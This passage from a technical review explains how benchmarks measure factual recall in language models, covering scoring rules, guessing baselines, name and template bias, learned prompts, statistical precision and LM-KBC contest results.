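where $A$ is the list of possible answers and $w_1, \dots, w_{m_a}$ are the tokens of the statement that contains answer $a$. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token after reading those before it. The sum is therefore the logarithm of the probability of the whole statement, and the value closest to zero wins. In the researchers' illustration with four cities, Kampala gets −6.2, Bandar Seri Begawan −7.1, Thimphu −8.4 and Buenos Aires −9.8, so the model passes.

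BERT doesn't read from left to right, so the program can't use the formula for it. Instead, the program masks each token in turn, together with any later tokens of the same word, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that BERT gives to the hidden tokens. The total is not a true probability of the statement, but it allows BERT and GPT-style models to be tested on the same questions. Answers can be any number of tokens long and appear anywhere in the sentence.

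Wiland and colleagues also tried the average per token instead of the sum, and it generally gave lower scores. They explain why with the word "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". After the first two pieces the third is almost certain, so it raises the average whether or not "souvenir" fits the sentence. An average can therefore favour long answers over a single-token word such as "gift".

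The scores, averaged over the three templates, were as follows:

| Model | All relations | One-to-one | Many-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 66.9% | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| OPT-30b | 47.9% | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| BERT-large | 19.9% | 16.6% | 20.3% |
| Random choice | 4.7% | 1.7% | 5.1% |

Cardinality makes little difference here, but on LAMA, BERT-large did more than twice as well on one-to-one facts as on many-to-one facts. However, the comparison depends on how researchers select facts and answers. The larger version of BEAR has longer answer lists and less famous subjects, and Llama-2-13B scored 54.3% on its one-to-one relations and 41.2% on its many-to-one relations.

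The overall scores also hide the effect of wording. BERT-base averaged 18.4% with a standard error across templates of only 0.4 points, even though its score on "capital of" varied between 20% and 65%. Using three templates limits the effect of wording fairly well in an average over 60 relations, but much less in the score for any one relation. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), which uses BEAR to study whether models' confidence matches their accuracy, raises the number of templates to five.

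To check that BEAR measures what models have learned, the researchers ran it on BioGPT, which has the same design as GPT-2 but was trained only on the titles and abstracts of biomedical articles. BioGPT scored 10.8%, compared with 19.0% for GPT-2-medium. This is consistent with the score depending on general knowledge in the training text, although BioGPT still did better than random choice.

Ranking always produces an answer from the list, even one the model might never have written by itself. For example, Llama-2-13B's top choice for the employer of the jazz pianist Mary Lou Williams was Google. Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it. In *Memory vs. Context?*, models that wrote none of the book authors correctly still preferred the right author to a random wrong one at least half the time. Chance alone would give half, so this is weak evidence of knowledge. A ranking score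 for one relation is therefore not comparable with a free-answer score for another.

### Matching the answer

If the model writes its own answer, a program has to decide whether it is correct. KAMEL requires an exact match, which is strict about form. A looser rule accepts any output that contains the correct answer. *Memory vs. Context?* applies this rule to the first ten tokens, while Liu and colleagues require the output to begin with the answer. Looser rules allow extra words, but they can also give credit to a model that names several candidates.

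Much of the research on mechanisms checks only the first token of the answer, because that is what the model predicts from the hidden state under study. This check can't distinguish answers that start with the same token. For the 47-relation set, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, counted how many of a relation's distinct answers share their first token with another answer. The proportion was 61% for mothers, 58% for fathers and 45% for universities. Of the 69 universities, 29 begin with "University".

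OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation. A first-token test counts this as correct for a graduate of the University of Chicago, although the same token also begins "University of Oxford" and "University of Tokyo". Such answers have a share above 25% in only 6 of the 47 relations, so they distort comparisons between relations more than they distort the overall average.

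Scoring the complete answer solves this. The program can let the model finish and compare the full name with the correct answer, or multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Wu and colleagues use this product to rank their 100 options. For "University of Chicago", the probability of "University" may be high for nearly everyone in the list, but the probability of "Chicago" will be high only if the model connects that person with that university. Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers for relations where some answers unavoidably share a beginning.

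### Several correct answers, or none

A country's neighbours need a different kind of score, because one correct answer doesn't show that the model knows the rest. F1, the score that KAMEL reports, combines precision ($P$), which is the share of the model's answers that are correct, with the share of correct answers found ($R$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is high only if both are high.

Germany has nine neighbours. In *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, BERT's most probable answer was Poland, with a probability of 0.14. Austria (0.12) and France (0.09) came next, then Italy at 0.06, Belgium at 0.05, and Russia and Switzerland at 0.04 each. Italy and Russia are wrong. The score depends on where the researcher cuts the list:

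| Answers kept | Correct | Precision | Share found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable one | 1 of 1 | 100% | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| Most probable three | 3 of 3 | 100% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Probability of 0.05 or more | 4 of 5 | 80.0% | 44.4% | 57.1% |
| All seven | 5 of 7 | 71.4% | 55.6% | 62.5% |

A LAMA-style test would look only at the first row and might give full marks.

The study covers seven relations, with about 200 subjects for each, and tunes the cut-off separately for each relation. Keeping a fixed number of answers gave the best average F1, 49.5%, and a probability threshold gave 47.4%. Even choosing the best number of answers for each subject would have given only 61.3%, because BERT ranked some correct answers below wrong ones and never produced 28% of the correct answers.

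When the number of answers was fixed, F1 was 80.1% for the official languages of countries, 54.2% for their neighbours, 38.8% for the instruments musicians play and 27.3% for people's occupations. Official languages are easier partly because many countries have just one. For occupations, BERT tended to give only common professions, while the data include 17 for Donald Trump. Fame also matters, as F1 for neighbours was only 22.9% when the questions were about states and provinces, many of them obscure, instead of countries.

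The researchers also tried using BERT to determine how many answers to accept. When they asked how many neighbours a country has, BERT nearly always gave a number above ten, so precision dropped to 21.9%. When they asked separately whether each candidate was correct, BERT almost always answered "yes", and precision fell to 1.9%. Newer models that follow instructions can write a list and end it themselves, but each answer then affects the probability of the next.

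If the correct answer is an empty list, precision and the share found both involve division by zero, so the scorer has to set a rule in advance, such as giving full marks to an empty answer and none to any other. The question must also make clear that "none" is possible, and the reference answers have to fit its wording. The 2023 study lists three neighbours for Palau, a country of islands, presumably because Wikidata counts sea borders. A model that answered "none", which is correct for land borders, would be marked wrong. The yearly LM-KBC contest avoids this by asking only about land borders.

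### Checking for scoring faults

Before concluding that a model can't recall the facts in a relation, researchers can read a sample of the answers marked wrong. Some will be other names for the right answer. A list of aliases like KAMEL's accounts for these, but not for correct answers that are less precise than the expected one. Hagström and colleagues found overlapping options in 12 of ParaRel's relations. Places of birth, for example, include both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model that chooses Scotland for someone born in Glasgow is marked wrong. If such cases are common in one relation and rare in another, the template should specify how precise the answer has to be.

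Outdated answers produce a different pattern, because the model's "errors" are true at some other date. *Memory vs. Context?* gives the example of the men's football world champions, who were Argentina from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A test written before that match will mark Spain as wrong. The remedy is to date each fact, put the date in the question, and check whether wrong answers match earlier or later entries in the database. Some answers are disputed rather than outdated. LAMA listed Serbia as the answer for a neighbour of Albania, which is right only if Kosovo counts as part of Serbia. BERT-large answered Greece, Turkey and Kosovo to three wordings of the question, and LAMA's scoring would reject all three.

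Ambiguous names are harder to spot, because the model may be correctly answering a question about someone else. In BEAR, "Ronaldo" means the striker Ronaldo Luís Nazário de Lima, so the correct answer for the country he represents is Brazil. Llama-2-13B chose Portugal, Cristiano Ronaldo's country, with a probability of 95% among the listed options. Hagström and colleagues found two entries called "Audi R8" in ParaRel, one for a racing prototype and one for a sports car. They also found that Sony and Nintendo were each marked as the only correct maker of the SNES-CD games console. They removed every subject that appeared more than once in a relation, and dropped the official-language relation entirely because 280 of its 900 entries were duplicates.

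A name can be unique in the dataset but not in the training text, and removing duplicates doesn't catch this. Rohweder and colleagues looked for such cases by reading out what OLMo-3-7B's hidden states made it likely to say after "X is known for". For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel much better. For the star rho01 Cnc, where "Cnc" stands for the constellation Cancer, they found "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also an abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools. Models can differ in which person or thing they associate with a name, so the check has to be repeated for each model. A simple version is to ask the model who or what the subject is, and to score facts separately if it describes the wrong one.

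## Separating recall from guessing

Guessing makes a score too high, unlike the faults described so far, which mostly make it too low. A model can name a person's native language correctly without having learned anything about that person. It can give the answer that is most often correct, infer Italian from an Italian-sounding name, or fill the blank with whichever word the template makes most likely. Some relations give a model many ways to guess correctly and others almost none, so differences in raw scores partly reflect how easy each relation is to guess.

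### The majority baseline

The simplest guess is a relation's most common answer, and researchers call the accuracy of always giving that answer the majority baseline. According to *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, this baseline averages 22.0% over LAMA's 41 relations, while BERT-base averages 31.1% with LAMA's own prompts. The baseline is 72% for continents (guessing Antarctica), 60% for native languages (French) and 55% for musical genres (jazz), but it averages under 2% for the two relations between places and their capitals.

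A simple formula corrects for this. Suppose a model recalls a share $k$ of the facts and gives the most common answer to every other question. If that answer is right with frequency $b$, the accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)b$, and therefore

$$k = \frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

In the 47-relation set, one relation asks which continent a landmark is on. In the test by Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J answered correctly for an average of 797.5 of the 939 landmarks not used as examples, or 85%. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) drops this relation from its analysis because the answer is Antarctica for 74% of the landmarks. Corrected for the 74% that a model would score by always answering Antarctica, GPT-J's score is $(0.85 - 0.74)/(1 - 0.74)$, or about 42%.

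The correction changes little for mothers. GPT-J named 18.5% of them correctly. The 994 people have 962 different mothers, so no single name can be right more than 33 times. The baseline is therefore 3% or less, and the corrected score is between 16% and 18.5%. GPT-J's score for continents is more than four times its score for mothers before correction, and two to three times afterwards. Strictly, the baseline should use the same scoring rule as the accuracy. GPT-J's answers had to match only on the first token, and the most common first token is probably right more often than the most common full name.

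A baseline as high as 74% also magnifies noise, so the corrected score is a poor measure of recall unless accuracy is very stable. GPT-J's accuracy on continents had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across different sets of solved examples. Correcting for the baseline divides this by 0.26, which gives a standard deviation of about 31 points. The corrected score of 42% would fall to 11% or rise to 73% if accuracy changed by one standard deviation.

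The formula also fails if a model guesses in some other way. BERT-base got only 25.4% of LAMA's continents right, so its corrected score is −169%. It can't have been answering "Antarctica" every time it was unsure. For the mountain Snowdon, it filled the blank in "Snowdon is located in ___" with "Wales", which is true but isn't a continent. Even where the formula fits, it adjusts only the total and doesn't show which right answers were guesses. It also doesn't correct for guesses that vary by subject, such as those based on names.

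### Clues in the subject's name

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) illustrates how a model could guess a correct answer from a person's name without recalling the fact. BERT-base correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it could have guessed this because Jean is a typical French name. It wrongly gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also gave Albanian for Orane Demazis and English for Annick Alane, both of them French-speaking actors.

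To measure the effect, the researchers made a version of LAMA without helpful names, called LAMA-UHN. One filter deletes every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as the maker of the Apple Watch. A second filter covers people's birthplaces, places of death, nationalities and languages. It takes each part of the name separately and asks BERT to complete a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the right answer is among BERT's top three for any part of the name, the filter deletes the question. The effect on BERT-base varied greatly between relations:

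| Relation | Questions before / after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named after | 645 / 160 | 61.6% | 5.0% |
| Manufacturer | 982 / 191 | 85.6% | 31.4% |
| Native language | 977 / 415 | 72.2% | 45.8% |
| Place of birth | 944 / 728 | 21.1% | 9.8% |
| Capital | 703 / 534 | 62.2% | 51.5% |
| Capital of | 234 / 218 | 73.9% | 74.8% |

Filtering also changes the ranking of the relations. BERT-base did best on manufacturers before filtering, but afterwards manufacturers ranked below native languages and both capital relations.

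The remaining questions might simply be harder, for instance because they concern less famous people. Poerner and colleagues could check this with a version of BERT in which they replaced the subject's name with a vector learned from Wikipedia's text and links, so that the model had no access to the name's spelling. The names explain most of BERT's drop, since this version's average fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% after filtering, while ordinary BERT-base fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

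The filtered score still doesn't measure recall for people in general. It excludes Jean Marais even if BERT had learned his native language, and it keeps a disproportionate number of people with misleading names. Filtering also doesn't lower the majority baseline. Guessing the most common answer for each relation scores an average of 23.8% on LAMA-UHN, slightly more than the 21.8% that Zhong and colleagues report for BERT-base with LAMA's prompts.

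Newer models also benefit from loose associations. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* gave models multiple-choice questions and varied the wrong options. One model got 67.4% of the English questions right when the wrong options were random, but 51.6% when they were close to the right answer in meaning and culture. With random options, a model can succeed by matching the subject to the right part of the world. Names made little difference in the test by Liu and colleagues, but those names belonged to characters in a story and gave no clue to the answer.

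### Templates that favour an answer

A template can favour an answer before anyone fills in the subject. To measure this, researchers put a meaningless token in the subject's place and look at the model's predictions. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, did this with "X is affiliated with the ___ religion", and BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) expresses the strength of such a preference as

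$$1 - \frac{H}{H_{\max}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and $H_{\max}$ is its value when all the candidate answers are equally probable. The result is 0 for a neutral template and 1 for a template that always produces the same answer. For the relation "instance of", the word "science" had an average probability of 8.3% over all the templates, but 52.8% with "Y contains X as one of its elements", where Y is the blank.

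This bias can hide stored facts as well as produce correct guesses. When Xu and colleagues asked BERT-base about the religion of Albanians, it answered "Christian". They then took the hidden state at the blank and subtracted the one the template produces without a subject. The answer changed to "Muslim", which LAMA counts as correct.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, conclude that BERT makes guided guesses, choosing among the answers that the template favours with only moderate influence from the subject. They built WIKI-UNI, a test with LAMA's 41 relations in which every answer to a relation is correct equally often. A relation's five most common answers cover 48% of the facts in LAMA, but only 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large's five most frequent answers made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and still made up 52% on WIKI-UNI, where its accuracy fell from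 30.4% to 16.5%. In more than half of the relations, the distribution of its answers also correlated at above 0.6 with what it predicted when the subject was missing.

The drop in raw accuracy on WIKI-UNI is poor evidence that BERT recalled almost nothing. Balancing the answers gives an obscure birthplace the same weight as London, and obscure places are harder even for a model that never guesses. An accuracy of 16.5% is also about ten times what guessing the most common answers would score on WIKI-UNI. Applying the majority correction to the averages, which is only a rough use of it, gives BERT-large 11% on LAMA and 15% on WIKI-UNI.

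The study's evidence about choosing templates is more convincing. For the relation "work location", BERT-large scored 11.0% with "X used to work in Y" and 40.3% with "X was born in Y". The second template is about birthplace rather than workplace, but the places the model favours when given it are much closer to the mix of answers in LAMA. Some people work where they were born, which may also raise the score. A researcher who picked the template with the highest score would pick the wrong one.

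### Prompts trained on facts

A program that searches for high-scoring prompts can find many such matches. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, puts a few arbitrary tokens between the subject and the blank. It then replaces them one at a time with whatever tokens make the right answers most probable on up to 1,000 training facts per relation, none of which are in LAMA. The resulting prompts are hard to read. The one for employers is "X 1987adeNBC computing succeeded ___", which makes BERT-base answer "IBM" for more than 95% of LAMA's subjects.

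Zhong and colleagues introduced OptiPrompt, which drops the requirement that prompts consist of real words. It adjusts the vectors that stand for the prompt's words, each of them 768 numbers long in BERT-base, and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. Given $N$ training facts for a relation, it looks for the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ that maximise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(o_i \mid s_i, v_1, \dots, v_m),$$

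which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer $o_i$ when the prompt contains the subject $s_i$. BERT-base scored 31.1% on LAMA with the hand-written prompts, 42.2% with AutoPrompt and 48.6% with OptiPrompt.

The improvement could mean that BERT had stored more facts than the hand-written prompts elicited, or that the new prompts had picked up information from the facts they were trained on. To separate these explanations, Zhong and colleagues trained prompts for a model with BERT's design but random weights. That model has learned nothing, so any correct answers must come from the prompts' training facts. AutoPrompt scored 0%, but OptiPrompt scored 19.9% on a slightly reduced version of LAMA. Nearly all of this came from prompts that produced the most common answer. OptiPrompt scored 0.0% on capitals, but 72.3% on continents and 55.3% on genres,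 exactly the scores from always answering "Antarctica" and "jazz".

Words in subjects' names can also give away the answer. The researchers fitted a naive Bayes classifier to the training facts, using only how often each answer occurs and which words occur in the subjects' names. Without a language model, it identified 62.0% of LAMA's manufacturers, because names like "Chevrolet Impala" include the manufacturer. It also got 59.6% of "member of" right, since subjects with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA, the sport's world governing body.

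Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if at least one of three guessers gets it right: the naive Bayes classifier, a BERT trained on the facts from random weights, or a BERT trained on them after a reset of its word vectors alone. The remaining facts are hard. BERT-base's scores were as follows:

| Relation | Easy / hard facts | Hand-written, easy | Hand-written, hard | OptiPrompt, easy | OptiPrompt, hard |
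|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 10,546 / 23,493 | 41.5% | 24.3% | 75.6% | 33.0% |
| Genre | 535 / 396 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 92.9% | 24.0% |
| Instrument | 243 / 706 | 7.8% | 7.5% | 88.1% | 1.4% |
| Native language | 668 / 309 | 75.7% | 64.4% | 95.7% | 67.6% |
| Manufacturer | 791 / 182 | 94.7% | 45.6% | 95.8% | 50.0% |
| Capital of | 1 / 232 | 100% | 73.7% | 0.0% | 56.9% |

OptiPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by 34 points on easy facts and 9 points on hard ones, so much of its advantage probably comes from the training facts. Its 92.9% on genre mostly reflects how common jazz is. But it also got 24.0% of the hard genre facts right, while the hand-written prompt got almost none, which suggests that BERT had stored some genres that the hand-written prompt failed to elicit. On instruments, OptiPrompt did worse than the hand-written prompt on hard facts, apparently because it learned to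 produce "piano" for almost everyone.

"Capital of" has only one easy fact, so training offered almost nothing to exploit. On the remaining facts, the learned prompt scored 17 points below the hand-written one. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for this relation and that those few are hard for the search to find. A learned prompt can therefore underestimate recall on one relation and overestimate it on another.

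Hard facts can still be guessed. The three guessers were given at most 1,000 facts per relation, while BERT was trained on Wikipedia, which contains far more names. On native languages, BERT-base with the hand-written prompt scored 64.4% on the hard facts but 45.8% on LAMA-UHN, whose filter uses BERT's own associations with names.

The correction formula can also use the guessers as its baseline instead of the most common answer. For manufacturers, BERT-base's corrected score is 84% with the most common maker as the baseline, 62% with naive Bayes, and about 28% with the BERT with reset word vectors, which got 80.0% right. The lowest figure is close to the 31.4% that remains after Poerner and colleagues' filter. A corrected score therefore means little unless the researcher states which kind of guess it corrects for.

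### When a good guess counts

One could object that a good guess from a name is itself learned knowledge. A model that answers "French" for Jean Marais has learned that Jean is a French name, which is true and useful. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) treats predicting nationality from names as a task in its own right. Someone who has never heard of the BMW E9 would also say that BMW made it, and few people would call that a mistake in the quiz.

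Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, take the opposite view, because rules about names overgeneralise and make a model's answers unreliable. They examined 1,209 facts from earlier research on how models recall facts, all of which GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, completes correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on surface clues. They then built a stricter collection, in which an answer counts as exact recall only if it is correct, concerns a well-known subject, is among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases, and has no detected clue in the name or template. 191 facts passed for GPT-2 XL and 601 for Llama 2 13B. The researchers acknowledge that their filters miss some clues, especially in the names of things other than people.

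Whether to count correct guesses depends on the purpose of the test. Testers should count them when predicting how often users will get a right answer about similar people, since users benefit from correct guesses too. They should exclude guesses when studying what a model has stored about individuals or how it retrieves a stored fact. They should also exclude guesses when comparing recall between relations, because a model can often guess a person's native language from their name but can seldom guess who their mother is.

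People like Daniel Ceccaldi, whose names suggest a wrong answer, are the most informative cases. A tester can report accuracy on them separately from accuracy on people whose names suggest the right answer. A model that does well only when the name suggests the right answer is guessing from names, while similar scores on both groups are good evidence of recall.

### A checklist for testers

- **Majority baseline.** Find the most common answer among the facts actually tested, and score it by the same rule as the model's answers. Report the raw accuracy, the baseline and the corrected score for each relation.
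- **Name-only baseline.** Ask the model what each part of the subject's name suggests, without asking about the subject, and score the replies as if they were answers to the real question. Count separately the questions whose answer appears in the subject's name.
- **Balanced answers.** Use a set of facts in which each answer is correct equally often, as in BEAR, and check whether the model still gives a few answers far too often.
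- **Invented subjects.** Put made-up names of similar origin into the same template to see which answers the model gives without any fact to recall. The names must not resemble real ones too closely, because the three models in *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reliably took slightly misspelled names for the public figures they resembled.

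## Comparing recall across relation types

Hernandez and colleagues published how many facts three models got right for each of their 47 relations. These counts are enough for a complete worked comparison. The models, GPT-2 XL (2019), GPT-J (2021) and LLaMA-13B (2023), are old, so the figures illustrate the method but are no guide to current systems.

Comparing recall across relations starts with subtracting from each relation's total the eight facts used as solved examples in GPT-J's prompts. GPT-J got all 16 remaining capitals right, but dividing by all 24 countries on the list would give 67% instead of 100%. The same mistake would lower the figure for mothers only from 18.5% to 18.4%.

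| Relation | Facts tested on GPT-J | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 16 | 96.9% | 100% | 80.5% or 95.6% |
| Native language | 911 | 76.5% | 79.1% | – |
| Constellation of a star | 354 | 59.4% | 78.1% | – |
| Maker of a product | 514 | 51.1% | 71.3% | 81.5% |
| Chief executive | 290 | 5.3% | 31.1% | 53.1% |
| Father | 983 | 11.1% | 21.0% | 68.5% |
| Mother | 986 | 8.5% | 18.5% | 62.0% |
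| Occupation | 813 | 5.2% | 16.2% | 49.5% |

Six of LLaMA-13B's counts, including those for native languages and constellations, are exactly 200 in every run. That looks like a cap, so the table omits them. The number of facts tested on this model is also slightly uncertain. Hernandez and colleagues report using five solved examples per prompt for LLaMA-13B, but on currencies, lead singers and the first letters of words, its count was always eight below the total, as if it had eight examples and got everything else right. Assuming eight examples instead of five barely changes the result for mothers (62.2% instead of 62.0%), but changes the result for capitals by 15 points.

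All these percentages include lucky guesses, which inflate native languages far more than mothers.

### How precise the percentages are

The usual formula for the standard error gives zero for a score of 16 out of 16, which can't be right. A better approach is to ask which true accuracies could plausibly produce such a score. A model with a true accuracy of $p$ gets 16 out of 16 with probability $p^{16}$, and this falls to 2.5% at

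$$p = 0.025^{1/16} \approx 0.79.$$

A perfect score on 16 countries is therefore compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%, which is GPT-J's score on native languages.

The researchers repeated the test with 24 different sets of examples, and GPT-J got 16 capitals right every time. Every country was almost certainly among the test questions at least once, so GPT-J effectively got 24 out of 24. This raises the lower limit to 86%.

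For mothers, the standard formula works well:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.185 \times 0.815}{986}} \approx 0.024.$$

GPT-J scored 18.5% on mothers, with a 95% interval of about 2.5 points either side, and 31.1% on chief executives, with an interval of about 5 points either side. The difference is 12.6 points, with an interval from about 7 to 18, so GPT-J almost certainly did better on chief executives than on mothers. It scored 2.4 points higher on fathers than on mothers, which is within the margin of error.

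These intervals cover only the variation due to which facts are on the list, and they assume that the list is a random sample of similar facts. Recall also varies with the choice of solved examples. For mothers, this variation is small, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across the 24 sets of examples. For athletes' positions, GPT-J averaged 25.8% with a standard deviation of 10 points, several times the sampling error. A researcher who tried only one set could have found recall for this relation to be well above that for chief executives or about the same as that for occupations.

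Comparing every pair of relations also risks finding false differences. The 47 relations form 1,081 pairs, and a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 54 of them even if no two relations differed. It is safer to decide in advance which pairs to compare.

### Averaging over relations or over facts

Researchers often reduce such a table to one number per model, and there are two ways to do it. If $c_r$ is the number of correct answers for relation $r$, $n_r$ the number of facts tested and $R$ the number of relations, the averages are

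$$\text{over facts} = \frac{\sum_r c_r}{\sum_r n_r}, \qquad \text{over relations} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_r \frac{c_r}{n_r}.$$

On the 26 factual relations, GPT-J scores 49.0% averaged over facts and 65.8% averaged over relations. Nine of these relations have 30 facts or fewer, and GPT-J averages 93% on them. These nine make up 1.5% of the test questions but carry 35% of the weight in the average over relations.

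The average over relations measures how well a model does on a typical relation, but it gives small, noisy relations as much weight as large ones. The average over facts is more stable, but it depends on how many facts the researchers happened to collect for each relation. Neither average accounts for how often people ask about each relation, such as a person's mother or a country's capital.

The choice of average can also change which model scores higher. In *LM-KBC 2025*, Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues report that all five entrants in that year's LM-KBC contest beat the organisers' baseline program in the official ranking, which averages F1 over 477 questions. The fifth-placed system scored 21.6% and the baseline 21.2%. When F1 is averaged over the six relations instead, the fifth-placed system scores 17.9% and the baseline 22.4%.

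The fifth-placed system beat the baseline on only two relations, the stock exchanges where companies trade (39.0% against 16.7%) and the cities where people died (52.0% against 8.0%). These two relations have 200 of the 477 questions, so they make up 42% of the official average but only a third of an average that counts each relation equally. The system scored zero on prize winners, against 11.7% for the baseline, but that relation has only 10 questions.

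A score's name doesn't always show which average was used. *Knowledge Graph Construction from Pre-Trained Language Models* (Albert-Roulhac, 2026), a thesis describing the system that won the contest, defines "macro-F1" as an average over relations. But its headline score of 44.4% is the average over questions, while the average over relations is 41.4%.

### Scores by relation in the yearly contests

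The contest has changed its relations and rules several times. The 2023 edition had 21 relations and an open track where entrants could use any model and give it retrieved text. The best system, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reached an F1 of 70.1%, while a BERT baseline scored 14.2%. *LM-KBC 2023*, by Kalo, Singhania and colleagues, lists the five easiest relations as Nobel Prizes, the elements in a chemical compound, official languages, the countries in a river's basin and causes of death. The five hardest were employers, autobiographies, professions, borders between states or provinces, and band members.

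In 2025 every entrant had to use Qwen3-8B, without retrieval or fine-tuning. The 2026 edition, which AKBC (2026) hosted, kept those two bans but allowed any open models with up to 32 billion parameters in total. Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026), in *REAP*, entered a system built on Mistral-Small-24B, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. The F1 scores by relation were:

| Relation | Test questions | Baseline, 2025 | Winner, 2025 | Bui and colleagues, 2026 |
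|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land borders of a country | 67 | 70.3% | 89.0% | 95% |
| Stock exchange of a company | 100 | 16.7% | 54.3% | 73% |
| City of death | 100 | 8.0% | 56.0% | 53% |
| Area of a place | 100 | 24.0% | 32.0% | 77% |
| Capacity of a venue | about 100 | 4.0% | 9.0% | 23% |
| Winners of a prize | 10 | 11.7% | 8.3% | 37% |

Better recall explains only part of the rise in area scores from 32% to 77%. Before the 2026 contest, the organisers corrected the units of some areas and added alternative names for answers. Albert-Roulhac explains that the 2025 scoring accepted only one form of each name, so "USA" was wrong if the database had "United States of America". The 2026 model is also three times as large as the 2025 model. Bui and colleagues scored 54 points higher on areas than on capacities. The type of answer can't explain this gap, because both are numbers and both count as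 correct within 5%. They report that the model often confused venues with larger ones of a similar name.

The scores for city of death are also misleading, because an empty answer gets full marks when the person is alive or the city is unknown. The published figures for 2025 imply that this applied to 57 or 58 of the 100 people, so a program that always left the answer blank would have scored 57% or 58%, slightly more than the winner. The figures also imply that the winner named the right city for only 6 or 7 of the remaining people, and the baseline for 7 or 8. The winner's 48-point lead therefore came from correctly leaving answers blank. If the 2026 test had a similar share of empty answers, always leaving the answer blank would have done at least as well as the 53% scored that year.

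The way a system asks for facts also affects recall, more for some relations than for others. When Bui and colleagues removed the step-by-step reasoning from their prompts, the score on their validation questions fell from 98% to 27% for land borders and from 82% to 55% for areas. Part of this drop comes from the format, since the model had to recall the facts and write them as a valid list at once. For prizes, they asked separately about winners from different periods, and the score fell from 25% to zero when they asked a single question per prize instead.

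Albert-Roulhac tested two changes separately on Qwen3-8B, using validation questions. Combining 20 answers instead of using one raised the average from 33.1% to 37.8%, and adding written reasoning raised it to 41.7%. But with 20 answers, reasoning raised the score for land borders from 79.4% to 91.1% and lowered the score for cities of death from 48.0% to 43.0%. A ranking of relations therefore depends partly on the prompting method.

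### Obscure subjects

Most tests favour subjects that someone has written about. To measure this effect, *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) introduced WD-KNOWN, a random sample of Wikidata for LAMA's 41 relations. It has almost 4 million facts about nearly 3 million subjects, many without a Wikipedia page or even an English name.

The researchers wanted to know how many facts BERT could add to a database with few errors. They sorted its answers by probability, accepted them from the top until precision fell below 90%, and reported the share of correct answers found up to that point:

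| Relation | LAMA | WD-KNOWN |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 68% | 61% |
| Official language | 37% | 25% |
| Headquarters | 52% | 4% |
| Manufacturer | 86% | 3% |
| Capital | 60% | 1% |
| Capital of | 81% | 0.6% |

A score near zero on this measure means that even BERT's most confident answers were too unreliable to reach 90% precision, not that BERT got nearly everything wrong. The answer format also accounts for some of the drop, because BERT could fill the blank with only one token and about 47% of WD-KNOWN's answers are longer. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT on facts from each relation and added up to 2,000 answers to its vocabulary, the score for manufacturers rose from 3% to 15%.

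BERT remained accurate on the native languages of little-known people mainly because it could infer them, often from the people's names. Veseli and colleagues used tuned versions of the model to fill gaps in Wikidata and had people check 50 high-confidence answers for each of seven relations. The checkers judged 82% of the native languages to be true or plausible, although only 16% of those people had a page in the English Wikipedia. They judged only 22% of the manufacturers to be true or plausible, and the name of an obscure product seldom gives a similar clue to its maker. BERT did better on manufacturers than on native languages in a test of well-known subjects, but worse in a random sample.

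### Five states of a fact

BERT's failures on obscure subjects could mean that it never stored the facts or that it couldn't retrieve them. WikiProfile, the test by Calderon and colleagues, separates encoding from recall in much larger models. The researchers sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini-2.5-Pro pick out facts that were hard to guess, were unlikely to change and had a single answer. For each fact, Gemini also wrote encoding tasks, open questions and four multiple-choice questions. The researchers dropped any fact with a question that failed a check against Google Search, which left 2,150 facts.

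They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, the newest from late 2025. Each model answered every question both with and without "thinking", which means writing out intermediate steps before the answer. This produced more than 4 million responses for an automatic grader to mark. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with it 98.2% of the time. The results put each fact in one of five states for each model:

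| State | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
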